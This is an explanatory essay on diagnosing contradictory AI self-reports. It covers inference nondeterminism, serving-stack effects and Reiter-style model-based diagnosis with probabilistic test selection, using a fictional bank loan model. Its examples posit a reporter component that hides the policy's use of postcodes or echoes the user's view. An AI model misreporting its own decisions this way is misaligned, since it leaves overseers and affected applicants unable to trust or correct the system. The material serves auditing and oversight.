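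Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, normally keeps its earlier reasoning in the conversation so that it can see why it made each change. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that, from 26 March to 10 April 2026, a bug deleted that reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for more than an hour. Users noticed that the agent was forgetful, repeated itself and made odd choices of tools. If a user had asked why the agent made an edit, once before the deletion and once after, the second answer would have had to be a reconstruction and could easily have contradicted the first. Anthropic fixed the software that managed the conversation and did not need to retrain the model.

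#### Sampling, rounding and memory on the server

To remove the random draw, auditors often set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is, to zero. The software should then always pick the most probable token, but in practice the output can still vary. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test in which a large Qwen model was given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

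The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of an addition can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes requests from several users together, and the number of requests in a batch affects the order in which it adds numbers. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which of two closely matched tokens is chosen, and all the text after that token may then change. When the researchers used code that kept the order fixed, all 1,000 texts were identical. Setting a random seed doesn't solve this problem. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed makes the draw repeatable but doesn't affect the arithmetic.

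Servers also save intermediate results for the beginning of a prompt and reuse them when the same text comes back, as it does on every turn of a conversation. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) measured the effect of this reuse by sending one request at a time, which ruled out differences in batch size. With reuse off, repeated runs of eighty multi-turn tasks matched in every token. With it on, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters gave answers that differed from its recomputed ones in 37.4% of tasks at 16-bit precision, and in 82.5% when its weights were compressed to 4 bits. So an answer can depend on what the server processed earlier, which the request doesn't show. In a separate test on school mathematics, some answers changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, with no detectable net change in accuracy, so an average score would have hidden the instability.

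An auditor who controls the server should therefore turn this reuse off or use a deterministic mode. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) presents such a mode for the serving program SGLang. It makes output repeatable even above temperature zero, but slows inference by about 34% on average. Repeatable sampling at the normal temperature is usually more informative than temperature zero. Suppose a model favours "no" by 51 to 49 under one wording and "yes" by the same margin under another. At temperature zero, 20 runs of each wording would give 20 "no" answers and 20 "yes" answers, so a slight difference would look like a complete contradiction. Some models are also not meant to run at temperature zero. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* traces many complaints about odd test scores to wrong sampling settings, and Moonshot's own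 service now enforces a temperature of 1.0 when the model reasons before answering.

#### Format and wording

Changing the format of an answer may also change its substance. In April 2026 Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. After complaints, the company ran broader tests, removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each, and one test showed that this line had lowered performance by 3%. An auditor who asks for shorter self-reports could likewise change their content. The auditor can check for this by trying several formats, such as a forced yes or no, the same choice with "it depends" added, and free text. If the conflict occurs only with the forced choice, the format is the likely cause.

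When the wording of a question changes between two reports, the auditor should check the reports against the four conditions for a contradiction. If "could" becomes "did", the claim has changed and both reports may be true. If only the tone differs, a shift in the answers suggests that the reporter is too sensitive to its prompt or that the new wording altered the model's state. The auditor cannot tell which by rewording the question again.

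#### A second serving stack

In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five models on several serving programs with the same weights and prompts at temperature zero. One small reasoning model scored 78.5% on a mathematics test with the reference software and 61.9% with a program called Ollama. Much of the gap arose because Ollama added an extra token to the start of the prompt and penalised the model for repeating words. Turning off the penalty raised the score by 11.67 points, and removing the token raised it by 7.35. After Pape and colleagues aligned such settings, differences in arithmetic still changed some scores, but in no consistent direction.

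Switching stacks can thus change the prompt as well, so the auditor should check the tokens again on the new stack. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example, in which adding LangChain, a layer of software that handles prompts, moved a small Llama model's scores by an average of 0.049 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the model and engine were the same. Agreement between two stacks can also mislead, since both may use the same faulty template. The template that caused trouble for Kimi K2, for example, came with the model itself, so two stacks could both have used it.

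With a closed model, the nearest substitute is to query the same model through another cloud provider. This could have helped in 2025, when Anthropic's routing error affected 16% of requests to its Sonnet 4 model in the worst hour, but never more than 0.18% of those made through Amazon's service. A second bug, which put Thai or Chinese characters into some English answers, did not affect other companies' platforms. Anthropic's own tests had missed the problems that users were reporting.

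Changing one thing at a time works best when a conflict has a single cause, but sometimes it has several. Anthropic says that the line about word limits caused harm in combination with other changes to the prompt. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that when OpenAI's Codex team looked into complaints that its coding agent had got worse, it found a mixture of smaller faults and gradual changes in behaviour rather than one large fault. In such cases each change may shrink a conflict without removing it, so the auditor should repeat the counts after every change. In the essay example, the two wordings got "no" 90% and 25% of the time, a gap of 65 points. If a new answer format reduces the gap to 30 points, and enough repeats confirm this, the format explains part of the conflict and the auditor still has to find a cause for the rest.

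## What is the smallest set of faults that explains the contradictions?

A contradiction between two reports often has several possible explanations, some of which require two faults at once. Model-based diagnosis is a systematic way to list these explanations. *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (Reiter, 1987) gave the method a general mathematical form that applies to anything with a suitable logical description, and so in principle to an AI system. The fictional loan example below shows how the calculation would go.

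### Components, conflicts and diagnoses

Suppose the bank's model has refused an application, and an auditor asks in a chat window and on a web form whether the applicant's postcode affected the decision. The answer is no in the chat window and yes on the form. The system has four components: the policy P, the reporter R, the chat interface I1 and the form interface I2.

Reiter defines a system as a *system description* together with a finite list of components. The description is a set of logical sentences about how each component behaves when it works and how the components connect. Let e = 1 if the postcode affected the decision and e = 0 if it did not. Let r1 and r2 be the reporter's answers in the chat and on the form, and let s1 and s2 be what the auditor sees there, all coded in the same way. The description is then:

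- If P works, e = 0, because the bank forbids the use of postcodes.
- If R works, r1 = e and r2 = e.
- If I1 works, s1 = r1.
- If I2 works, s2 = r2.

The *observations* are further sentences, here s1 = 0 and s2 = 1. If all four components worked, s1 and s2 would both be 0, so at least one component has failed.

A *conflict set* is a set of components that cannot all be working, given the description and the observations. {R, I1, I2} is a conflict set because a working reporter would give the same answer twice and two working interfaces would pass it on unchanged, but the displays differ. {P, R, I2} is another, because the form would show no effect if those three were working. Both sets are minimal, meaning that removing any member leaves a set that is not a conflict set. {P, R, I1} is not a conflict set, because the chat window shows what those three would produce if they were working.

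A *diagnosis* is a minimal set of components whose failure would explain the observations. If the auditor marks these components as broken and all the others as working, the description no longer contradicts the observations, and no smaller part of the set achieves this. Reiter calls the minimality requirement the principle of parsimony. Without it, an auditor could always explain the contradictions by declaring every component broken.

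The description for the bank doesn't specify how a broken component behaves, so a broken reporter may give any answer, including a correct one. Researchers call this a weak fault model. *How should I compute my candidates?* (Rodler, 2022) notes that the minimal diagnoses then represent all the others, because a diagnosis that explains the contradictions still explains them when more components are assumed to be broken.

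### Why a diagnosis must hit every conflict

A *hitting set* for a collection of sets contains at least one member of each set. Reiter's central theorem is that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal conflict sets.

Suppose the auditor declares a set D of components broken. D explains the observations if the remaining components can all be working, which means they do not form a conflict set. Adding components to a conflict set always gives another conflict set, since the original members still cannot all work. The remaining components therefore form a conflict set exactly when they include every member of some minimal one. So D explains the observations exactly when it contains at least one member of each minimal conflict set, which makes it a hitting set. The minimal hitting sets are the diagnoses.

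In the loan example, R belongs to both conflict sets, and so does I2, so each of them is a hitting set alone. The only other minimal choice takes I1 from the first set and P from the second. This gives three diagnoses:

- {R}: the policy ignored the postcode, and the reporter described this correctly in the chat and wrongly on the form.
- {I2}: the reporter was right both times, but the form changed its answer.
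- {P, I1}: the policy used the postcode and the reporter disclosed it twice, but the chat interface turned the first disclosure into a denial.

A fault in P alone would not be enough, because both displays should then show an effect.

The theorem applies only when all the minimal conflict sets are known. *Exploring the Duality in Conflict-Directed Model-Based Diagnosis*, by Stern, Kalech and colleagues, gives small examples of the errors that occur when some are missing. In the bank's case, an auditor who had noticed only {R, I1, I2} would count {I1} as a diagnosis, although it leaves the form's answer unexplained. An auditor who had recorded only that the four components cannot all be working would wrongly count both {P} and {I1} as diagnoses. An auditor can catch these errors by checking each candidate against the description, with the suspected components marked as broken and the rest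 as working.

### Searching with a tree

With four components, an auditor could test all 16 possible sets. For larger systems, Reiter proposed a *hitting-set tree*, which finds conflict sets only as it needs them. It relies on a separate program, a theorem prover, to check whether there is a conflict set that avoids given components.

For the bank, the search starts by looking for any conflict set and might find {R, I1, I2}. It then makes one branch for each member. On the branch for R, it looks for a conflict set without R and finds none, so {R} is a diagnosis. On the branch for I1, it finds {P, R, I2} and splits again. On the branch for I2, no conflict set is left, so {I2} is a diagnosis. One level down, the branch for I1 and P also has no conflict set left, so {P, I1} is a diagnosis. The search closes the branches for I1 with R and I1 with I2 without looking for more conflict sets, because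 they contain diagnoses already found. In all, it looks for a conflict set five times. Since the search finishes each level before starting the next, it finds single faults first, then pairs, and an auditor can stop it at any size.

Reiter added another shortcut for when the theorem prover returns a conflict set that is larger than necessary. If the search later finds a smaller conflict set inside one it has already used, it cuts the branches for the surplus members. Greiner, Smith and Wilkerson found in *A Correction to the Algorithm in Reiter's Theory of Diagnosis* that this can lose a diagnosis. Their example has the conflict sets {a, b}, {b, c}, {a, c}, {b, d} and {b}, so the correct diagnoses are {a, b} and {b, c}. The search first reaches {a, b} by choosing a and then b. When it reaches the same set by choosing b and then a, it closes the second branch as a duplicate. It then finds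 the conflict set {b}, which lies inside the {a, b} used at the top of the tree, so it cuts the branch for a, which held the only remaining copy of the diagnosis {a, b}. An engineer would be left with only {b, c} and have no reason to inspect a.

Greiner and colleagues replaced the tree with a graph in which two branches can lead to the same point. If the search cuts one path to {a, b}, it can still get there by the other. They proved that the corrected search finds every minimal hitting set. The error cannot occur if the theorem prover returns only minimal conflict sets, but making them minimal takes extra work.

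*A Unified Framework for Runtime Verification and Model-Based Diagnosis in LOLA* (2026) points out that the number of possible sets doubles with each added component. In a system with 1,000 components whose smallest diagnosis has five members, a blind search would have to rule out about 41 billion sets of four first. Conflict sets let the search skip most of these, but Stern and colleagues note that finding all minimal conflict sets and finding their minimal hitting sets are both NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large case. Search time would matter to someone who divided the policy network into thousands of internal parts, but an auditor with four components can ignore it. For the bank, the difficult step is writing a correct description.

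### How the description changes the diagnosis

Small changes to the description or the observations can change which components come under suspicion. The table shows the original case and three variations.

| Case | Minimal conflict sets | Diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Original description | {R, I1, I2}, {P, R, I2} | {R}, {I2}, {P, I1} |
| No rule for P | {R, I1, I2} | {R}, {I1}, {I2} |
| P may act differently in the two contexts but should ignore the postcode in both | {P, R, I2} | {P}, {R}, {I2} |
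| Original description, plus a test in which the postcode changes the decision | {P}, {R, I1} | {P, R}, {P, I1} |

#### Without a rule for the policy

If the bank has never said how the policy should treat postcodes, neither e = 0 nor e = 1 counts as a fault. The two displays still disagree about a single decision, so the reporter or one of the interfaces must have failed. No diagnosis includes the policy, and more conflicting self-reports about that decision would not change this.

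#### When the policy may vary

The original description has one decision and therefore one value of e. Suppose instead that the bank processes the application again in each channel, and each report is about the decision made there. The auditor then needs two values, e1 for the chat and e2 for the form. A working policy ignores the postcode in both channels, so it is also stable across contexts.

{R, I1, I2} is no longer a conflict set, because a broken policy could have ignored the postcode in the chat and used it on the form, which would make both reports true. Only {P, R, I2} remains, so a fault in any one of its members would explain the contradiction. I1 is not in the set because the chat window shows what a working system would show. If the bank required only stability and did not forbid postcodes, the single minimal conflict set would be {P, R, I1, I2}, and any of the four could be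 faulty.

The auditor makes a similar choice about the reporter. The original description gives it two answers, r1 and r2, because a language model generates each answer separately. If the reporter instead produced one answer that both interfaces displayed, {I1, I2} would be a conflict set by itself. A faulty reporter alone could then no longer explain the contradiction, and the diagnoses would be {I2}, {P, I1} and {R, I1}.

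#### After a paired test

In a paired test, the auditor submits the same application twice, changing only the postcode. If the decision changes, and the auditor has repeated the test often enough to rule out chance, then e = 1 in the original description. P has then broken its rule, so {P} becomes a conflict set. If the reporter R and the chat interface I1 were both working, the chat window would have shown an effect, so {R, I1} is a conflict set too.

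The test rules out the diagnoses {R} and {I2}, because each assumed a working policy. {P, I1} is still possible, and there is a new diagnosis, {P, R}, in which the policy used the postcode and the reporter disclosed this on the form but denied it in the chat. The denial had looked correct because it agreed with the bank's rule, but the test showed that it was false.

Reiter proved that if every old diagnosis predicts the result of a measurement one way or the other, any new diagnosis must contain an old one that predicted the wrong result, plus at least one more component. In the bank's case, the new diagnosis {P, R} contains {R}, which predicted that the postcode would make no difference. In one of Reiter's examples, a device made of multipliers and adders has four diagnoses with one or two components each, and a single unexpected measurement replaces them all with four new ones of three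 components each. An auditor therefore cannot treat the first list of diagnoses as complete and just cross off entries as results come in. That method works only for single faults, and in the bank's case it would leave no diagnoses.

This calculation also assumes that the paired test is correct. If the auditor's test software could be wrong, the description should include it as a fifth component, T. The diagnoses are then {P, R}, {P, I1}, {T, R} and {T, I2}, and in two of them the policy is not faulty. A broken test could have reported a change in the decision that never happened, much as the faulty checkers for computer-use agents reported false failures.

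### When the smallest explanation misleads

"Smallest" can mean minimal in Reiter's sense, where no member of the diagnosis could be left out, or it can mean having the fewest members. Reiter rejected the second, stricter rule because it excludes plausible double faults, and the loan example supports his choice. Before the paired test, the stricter rule would have kept {R} and {I2} and dropped {P, I1}, the only diagnosis that includes the policy. If the policy does use postcodes, the bank would then have repaired the wrong part.

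Reiter expects single faults to be more likely than multiple faults because components normally fail independently. We can't determine from minimality alone whether a policy and a reporter in one network also fail independently, or how much more likely one diagnosis is than another.

A minimal diagnosis also does not show that the components it leaves out are working. The diagnosis {R} means that a broken reporter would be enough to explain the displays, but it is only an assumption that the policy works. Both P and R could have been faulty from the start, and the method did not list {P, R} before the paired test because R alone was enough at that point. *Model Based Diagnosis of Multiple Observations with Implicit Hitting Sets* (Ignatiev, Morgado and Marques-Silva, 2017) warns more generally that an analyst can often restore consistency by blaming components that have nothing to do with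 the real fault.

In the extreme case, a system's reports are false but consistent. Suppose the chat window and the form both show that the postcode had no effect. Nothing contradicts the description, so the only diagnosis is the empty set, even if the policy uses postcodes and the reporter hides it. If both show an effect, the reports agree with each other but conflict with the bank's rule, and the diagnoses are {P}, {R} and {I1, I2}. The method checks for departures from the description, and a contradiction between reports is only one kind.

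All of these results depend on the description being right. Wassermann's *Local Diagnosis* compares diagnosis to revising beliefs after a surprise, where one drops first the assumptions that components work and keeps the system description. This makes sense for a circuit with a reliable diagram, but an auditor's description of an AI system is partly guesswork. Under a weak fault model, the method would usually attribute a mistake in the description to some faulty component. If the bank had changed its rule to allow postcodes, the method would still produce diagnoses from the old rule.

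The auditor can sometimes narrow the list of diagnoses by adding the known ways a part can fail to the description. Reiter's theory allows this, and his example is a faulty resistor, which must be either open or shorted. Suppose the bank's engineers know that a broken form can only show a blank field. The form (I2) showed an answer, so it must have been working, which rules out {I2} and leaves {R} and {P, I1}. But if the form can also fail in a way the engineers haven't thought of, the added rule could wrongly rule out {I2}.

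The list of components must also be complete. Reiter concedes that the theory cannot handle bridge faults, which are accidental connections between two points of a circuit, because it needs a fixed list of everything that might fail. A language model could have a similar fault if being asked about postcodes changed how the policy treated them. The auditor would have to add another item that could fail to the list, namely the assumption that asking the model questions does not change its behaviour.

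### Diagnosing several observations together

One contradiction seldom identifies the fault, but a second can narrow the list of possible diagnoses. Suppose the results are reversed for another application, with an effect in the chat window and none on the form. Analysed alone, this second case has the diagnoses {R}, {I1} and {P, I2}, while the first had {R}, {I2} and {P, I1}. The auditor wants one set of broken components that explains both contradictions.

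Ignatiev and colleagues define such a diagnosis by giving each observation its own copy of the system description. Each copy has its own values for e, r1, r2 and the displays, but all copies share the marks that show which components are broken. A joint diagnosis must therefore include at least one component from each conflict set in every case. For the two applications, the conflict sets are {R, I1, I2}, {P, R, I2} and {P, R, I1}, and the diagnoses are {R}, {P, I1}, {P, I2} and {I1, I2}. The reporter is now the only component that could explain both contradictions by itself.

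Analysing each observation separately and combining the results later can be very slow. Ignatiev and colleagues built a family of logical formulas to show this. With the size parameter set to 10, most of the individual observations have 1,050,625 diagnoses each, and only one of these also explains all the other observations. Instead of listing them, their program computes a minimal hitting set for the conflict sets found so far and checks it against each observation in turn. If a check fails, it extracts a new conflict set and tries again. The program solved all 1,140 formulas, the largest in about a tenth of a second, while the better of two programs that listed diagnoses one observation at a time solved 185 within the ten-minute limit. The formulas were designed to be hard for separate analysis, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary problems. *Model-Based Diagnosis with Multiple Observations*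 (2025), which deals with C programs and circuits, describes a similar algorithm that needs at most one check per observation for each proposed set.

Joint diagnosis assumes that the system stays the same from one observation to the next. If the developer updated the model between the two applications, the auditor should not share the marks for P and R across them. Sharing the marks still allows a broken component to work correctly some of the time, because a weak fault model permits any behaviour. As a result, a case in which both displays match the description adds no conflict set. Even a thousand correct answers would not rule out a fault in the reporter, so the auditor needs statistics to learn anything from successful runs.

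### Solvers that repair statements

*BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) applied closely related mathematics to a language model's contradictory statements, though for a different purpose. It stored the model's yes-or-no answers about 85 animals and plants, along with rules such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail". Each answer had a weight that reflected the model's confidence, and each rule had a weight too. A program called a weighted MaxSAT solver then flipped answers to minimize the total weight of overridden answers and broken rules.

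For example, the model had answered that a pine is a plant and also that it is a vertebrate. Rejecting "plant" would have contradicted other answers, such as that a pine is a tree, so the solver rejected "vertebrate". After all the questions, consistency with the rules had risen from 72.5% for the raw answers to 96.0%. The F1 score, a measure of accuracy that combines precision and recall, had risen from 69.3 to 85.8. The solver also made new mistakes. The model had correctly denied that a rat is a cat, but rats have tails and catch mice, and enough of these weak hints led the solver to change the answer to yes.

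*Maieutic Prompting* (2022) applied a similar solver to explanations. The model explains why a statement might be true and why it might be false, then justifies those explanations. The solver chooses the truth values that fit together best. This method did better than ordinary prompting with a few examples on three benchmarks of common sense and fact checking.

More recent systems make the link to conflict sets explicit. *From Errors to Proofs* (2026) has a model translate a problem into formal constraints. If the constraints contradict each other, a program finds a minimal conflicting subset and returns it to the model for repair. *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning* (2026) does the same with the commitments a model makes over several turns of a conversation.

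Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, tested such a repair loop on 390 case files, each with several related questions. After every answer, a solver checks whether all the answers so far can be true together. If they cannot, the solver identifies a group of conflicting answers, and the model revises one or more of them. The share of question sets with fully compatible answers rose from 0.56 to 0.94, while accuracy on single questions changed little. The procedure gives priority to revising the newest answer and keeping the earlier ones. This limits disruption, but an auditor of self-reports has no reason to assume that the first answer was the true one.

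*Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) comes closest to Reiter's procedure. Its system, QXR, uses a language model to judge whether a group of claims in ordinary language can all be true. A search algorithm narrows each inconsistent group to a minimal one, and QXR then deletes a small hitting set of claims. Checking claims only in pairs would miss some contradictions. Suppose the bank's model reports that postcodes never affect its decisions, that two applications differed only in postcode, and that it approved one and refused the other. Any two of these claims can be true together, but all three cannot if the model's decisions involve no chance.

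He and colleagues compared QXR with asking a model directly for the largest consistent subset. On claims from the fact-checking dataset VitaminC, Claude Opus 4.6 kept 57% of the valid claims when asked directly and 97% with QXR, but on a second dataset, FEVER, it did slightly better when asked directly. QXR also depends on a judge that may wrongly label a group of claims consistent or inconsistent, whereas Reiter's theorem assumes that every such judgment is correct.

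All of these systems repair statements without locating a faulty component. QXR puts claims in the place of Reiter's components. Given only the two answers about the bank's decision, it would detect the conflict and delete one answer. That would remove the contradiction, but the auditor still would not know whether the policy, the reporter or an interface had failed. If the auditor also supplied the bank's rule as an established fact, QXR would have to delete the form's answer, which the paired test would later show to be true.

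## Which explanation is most likely, and what should be tested next?

The bank's auditor is left with three diagnoses: a faulty reporter ({R}), a faulty form ({I2}), or a faulty policy together with a faulty chat interface ({P, I1}). Minimality does not rank them. In *Diagnosing Multiple Faults*, de Kleer and Williams (1987) described the General Diagnostic Engine, a program that assigns each diagnosis a probability and uses these to choose the next measurement. They tested it on digital circuits. The loan example below uses the same mathematics with made-up fault rates.

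### From fault rates to probabilities

The engine needs a *prior* for each component, which is the probability that the component is faulty before anyone considers the contradiction. If components fail independently, the probability that exactly the members of a set D are faulty is

p(D) = ∏ p(c) for all c in D × ∏ (1 − p(c)) for all c not in D.

Suppose the priors are 0.10 for the policy, 0.20 for the reporter and 0.05 for each interface. Then:

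- {R}: 0.20 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.16245
- {I2}: 0.05 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.03420
- {P, I1}: 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.00380

Bayes' rule multiplies each of these numbers by the likelihood of the observations under that diagnosis, then rescales the products to add up to 1. If the two displays are equally likely under all three diagnoses, the likelihoods cancel, and dividing each number by the total of 0.20045 gives 0.81 for {R}, 0.17 for {I2} and 0.02 for {P, I1}.

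The engine calculates likelihoods slightly differently. It gives an observation likelihood 1 if the diagnosis predicts it, 0 if the diagnosis rules it out, and 1/m if the diagnosis makes no prediction and there are m possible results. A broken reporter may give any answer, so {R} predicts neither display and gets ½ × ½ = ¼, as does {P, I1}. {I2} predicts the denial in the chat but not what the form shows, so it gets ½. The probabilities become 0.69, 0.29 and 0.02, in the same order as before. De Kleer and Williams call the 1/m estimate "suspect" and report that replacing it with 1 rarely changes how many measurements the engine needs.

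The 0.02 understates the probability that the policy is faulty, because it takes into account only the three minimal diagnoses. Under a weak fault model, larger sets also explain the displays, and the engine counts them too. One of these is {P, R}, whose prior of 0.01805 is almost five times that of {P, I1}. If the auditor includes all 13 sets that explain the displays, again with equal likelihoods, the probability of a faulty policy is 0.11. It was 0.10 before the contradiction, so the contradiction is almost no evidence about the policy.

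Listing every possible diagnosis is too slow for large systems, so programs usually work with a few of the most probable ones. Leaving out the rest can change which test looks best. In a small example in *Random vs. Best-First* (Rodler, 2022), omitting one of four diagnoses reverses the choice between two tests. But in Rodler's experiments on eight faulty knowledge bases, samples of the most probable diagnoses led to the fault in fewer measurements than random samples did when the engine's rule was used to choose measurements.

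### Choosing the next test

The engine measures uncertainty by the entropy of the probabilities,

H = −Σ p(D) log₂ p(D).

Entropy is zero when one diagnosis is certain and highest when all are equally likely. For the bank's three diagnoses it is 0.79 bits. For each available test, the engine calculates the entropy that would remain after each possible result and weights it by the probability of that result. It then picks the test with the lowest expected entropy. De Kleer and Williams showed that the expected entropy after a test simplifies to

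H + Σ p(v) log₂ p(v) + p(U) log₂ m,

where p(v) is the probability of result v, m is the number of possible results, and p(U) is the total probability of the diagnoses that predict no particular result. This assumes that testing does not disturb the system. If every diagnosis predicts a result, the last term is zero, and the information gained depends only on how evenly the test divides the probability.

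If the auditor can read the raw answer behind the form, {I2} predicts a "no" that the form turned into a "yes", while {R} and {P, I1} both predict a "yes". These two results have probabilities 0.17 and 0.83, so the test yields −0.17 log₂ 0.17 − 0.83 log₂ 0.83 = 0.66 bits. The paired test, which changes only the postcode, separates {P, I1} from the other two explanations. Its results have probabilities 0.02 and 0.98, so it yields only 0.14 bits.

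| Test | {R} predicts | {I2} predicts | {P, I1} predicts | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the raw answer behind the form | Yes | No | Yes | 0.66 bits |
| Send a known "no" through the form | No | Nothing | No | 0.25 bits |
| Read the raw answer behind the chat | No | No | Yes | 0.14 bits |
| Run the paired test | No change | No change | Change | 0.14 bits |

Sending a known "no" through the form is of limited use because a broken form may still display some answers correctly. The form would show "yes" with probability 0.17/2, or about 0.085. That probability alone would give the test 0.42 bits of information, but the last term of the formula subtracts 0.17, leaving 0.25 bits.

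The auditor should therefore read the raw answer behind the form. If it is "no", only {I2} remains of the three diagnoses. If it is "yes", the probability of {R} rises to 0.98, and a paired test could then distinguish {R} from {P, I1}.

This ranking treats every distinction between diagnoses as equally important. A bank that may be breaking the law might care only about whether its policy is faulty. Among the three diagnoses, the paired test fully answers that question, yielding all 0.14 bits, while the raw answer behind the form yields about 0.005 bits. In that case, the auditor should run the paired test first. *Diagnosis with Behavioral Modes* (de Kleer and Williams, 1989) presents Sherlock, an extension of the engine that lets the user say which distinctions matter. The formula also assumes that all tests take equal effort, although reading a log may take a minute and a paired test needs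 many repeats.

Choosing a test by intuition may work less well than calculating which one to run. In *Can LLM Agents Efficiently Identify Appliance Faults?* (2026), language-model agents looked for the fault in a simulated appliance and usually needed more than one attempt. In about half of their turns, they chose a test to confirm something they already suspected, and these tests were generally not strategic. The figure is approximate because a model judged which tests were confirmatory. An auditor who suspected the reporter and ran the paired test to confirm that the policy was sound would be making a similar choice.

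The auditor can also design better tests instead of choosing from a fixed list. In *When Are Aggregate Agent Traces Diagnosable?*, Zhu and Chang (2026) planted faults in the policy of a simulated hotel-pricing agent, which was not a language model. They compared an exact search for the minimum-weight hitting set with a quick approximate method, and the two agreed in all 12 scenarios. They agreed because some of the tests changed only one component and checked only that component's response, so those tests identified the faults without a search. Zhu and Chang also found that a fault may leave no trace if the agent rarely enters the situations it affects, and their procedure gives no verdict in such cases. Similarly, if a bank's policy used postcodes only for self-employed applicants, a paired test on salaried applicants would show no change, but that result would not be evidence about whether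 postcode affected the refusal of a self-employed applicant.

#### When to stop testing

De Kleer and Williams suggest stopping when one diagnosis reaches a probability of about 0.9, or higher if a wrong diagnosis would have serious consequences. In one of their examples, stopping at 0.9 would mean replacing a working part. The circuit has three multipliers and two adders, each with a prior probability of 0.01 of being faulty. One multiplier and one adder are broken, and their errors cancel at one of the outputs. After three measurements, the diagnostic engine assigns a probability of 0.942 to a fault in the other adder, which is working. The fourth measurement proves that the multiplier is broken, and after the fifth the correct pair has a probability of 0.970.

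The faults in this example are unusual, and the engine correctly gave them a low probability. But an auditor of self-reports might see cancelling errors more often than an engineer does. For example, if a policy uses postcodes and the reporter denies it, the display still matches the bank's rule.

### How other priors change the answer

The priors are the weakest part of the calculation. The first row of the table repeats the original case. The second swaps the priors of the reporter and the form, which might be reasonable if the reporter is well tested and the form is new. The third is for an auditor who has good reason to suspect both the policy and the chat interface. Every row compares only the three minimal diagnoses and uses equal likelihoods.

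| Priors for P, R, I1, I2 | {R} | {I2} | {P, I1} | Raw answer behind the form | Paired test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10, 0.20, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.81 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.66 bits | 0.14 bits |
| 0.10, 0.05, 0.05, 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.81 | 0.02 | 0.70 bits | 0.14 bits |
| 0.50, 0.05, 0.20, 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.61 bits | 0.88 bits |

The second set of priors reverses which of the two single faults is more likely but does not change the best test. The third makes the double fault the most likely diagnosis and the paired test the better choice. Each of these two tests separates one diagnosis from the other two, so the better test is the one that singles out the diagnosis whose probability is closer to one half.

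An auditor can compare diagnoses by their relative weights, where each weight is the product of the members' odds, p/(1 − p). With the original priors, {R} has a weight of 0.25 and {P, I1} has a weight of 0.111 × 0.053, or about 0.006. If the other priors stayed the same, the policy's prior would have to exceed 0.83 for {P, I1} to become more likely than {R}. So an auditor who doubts that the policy's prior is exactly 0.10 can still be fairly confident that {R} is more likely, as long as the faults are independent.

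De Kleer and Williams expected to get a component's prior probability of failure from its manufacturer or from observation. Makers of language models don't publish failure rates for "the reporter", so an auditor would have to estimate them. For an interface, the auditor could send known answers through it and count how many come out changed. For the reporter, the auditor could ask about decisions that paired tests have already settled. Earlier audits could supply a rough figure for the policy.

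But these counts measure how often a component's output is wrong, whereas a prior is the probability that the component is faulty at all. A reporter that gets 20% of its answers wrong is certainly faulty if the description requires it to be right every time. The auditor could use the 20% as a prior only by redefining the fault as an error on this particular question. Rates from selected cases can also mislead. For example, the audit of computer-use benchmarks covered only runs that the checkers had marked as failures, so it does not give the checkers' overall error rate.

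Even research on diagnosis often lacks real fault rates. Rodler assigned priors at random, on the principle that a more complex sentence in a knowledge base is more likely to be wrong. An auditor of an AI system will usually lack real fault rates too. The most defensible approach is to repeat the calculation with a range of priors and rely only on conclusions that hold for all of them.

### Describing how a part fails

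Engineers usually know how a component is likely to fail. A light bulb, for example, burns out much more often than it gets stuck on. Sherlock represents this knowledge by giving each component several *behavioural modes*: one or more for normal operation, one for each known kind of failure, and one called "unknown". Each mode has a prior probability, and the priors for a component's modes add up to 1. A diagnosis assigns one mode to every component, and the diagnosis's prior probability is the product of the priors of those modes.

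De Kleer and Williams illustrate this with three inverters in a row, A, B and C. An inverter turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. With an input of 0, the final output should be 1, but it is 0. If a broken inverter may do anything, all three are equally suspect. If inverters nearly always fail by getting stuck at 1, B is probably the broken one. A and C should output 1 anyway, so getting stuck at 1 wouldn't explain the error. B should output 0, and if it were stuck at 1, C would turn that 1 into the wrong final output of 0.

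The same can be done for the bank's reporter. Suppose it has three ways to fail, which share its prior of 0.20:

- "Always denies" (0.12): it denies any effect of the postcode, whatever the policy does.
- "Repeats the user's view" (0.06): it agrees with whatever the question suggests.
- "Unknown" (0.02): it may give any answer.

Suppose also that the auditor's questions in the chat and on the form both suggested that the postcode had no effect. A reporter that always denies would have answered "no" both times, and so would one that repeats the user's view, so neither fits a working form that shows "yes". Minimality alone still allows {R}, but only if the reporter is failing in the "unknown" mode. With equal likelihoods as before, {R} falls from 0.81 to 0.30, while {I2} rises to 0.63 and {P, I1} to 0.07. The form is now the most likely fault, although no component's overall prior has changed.

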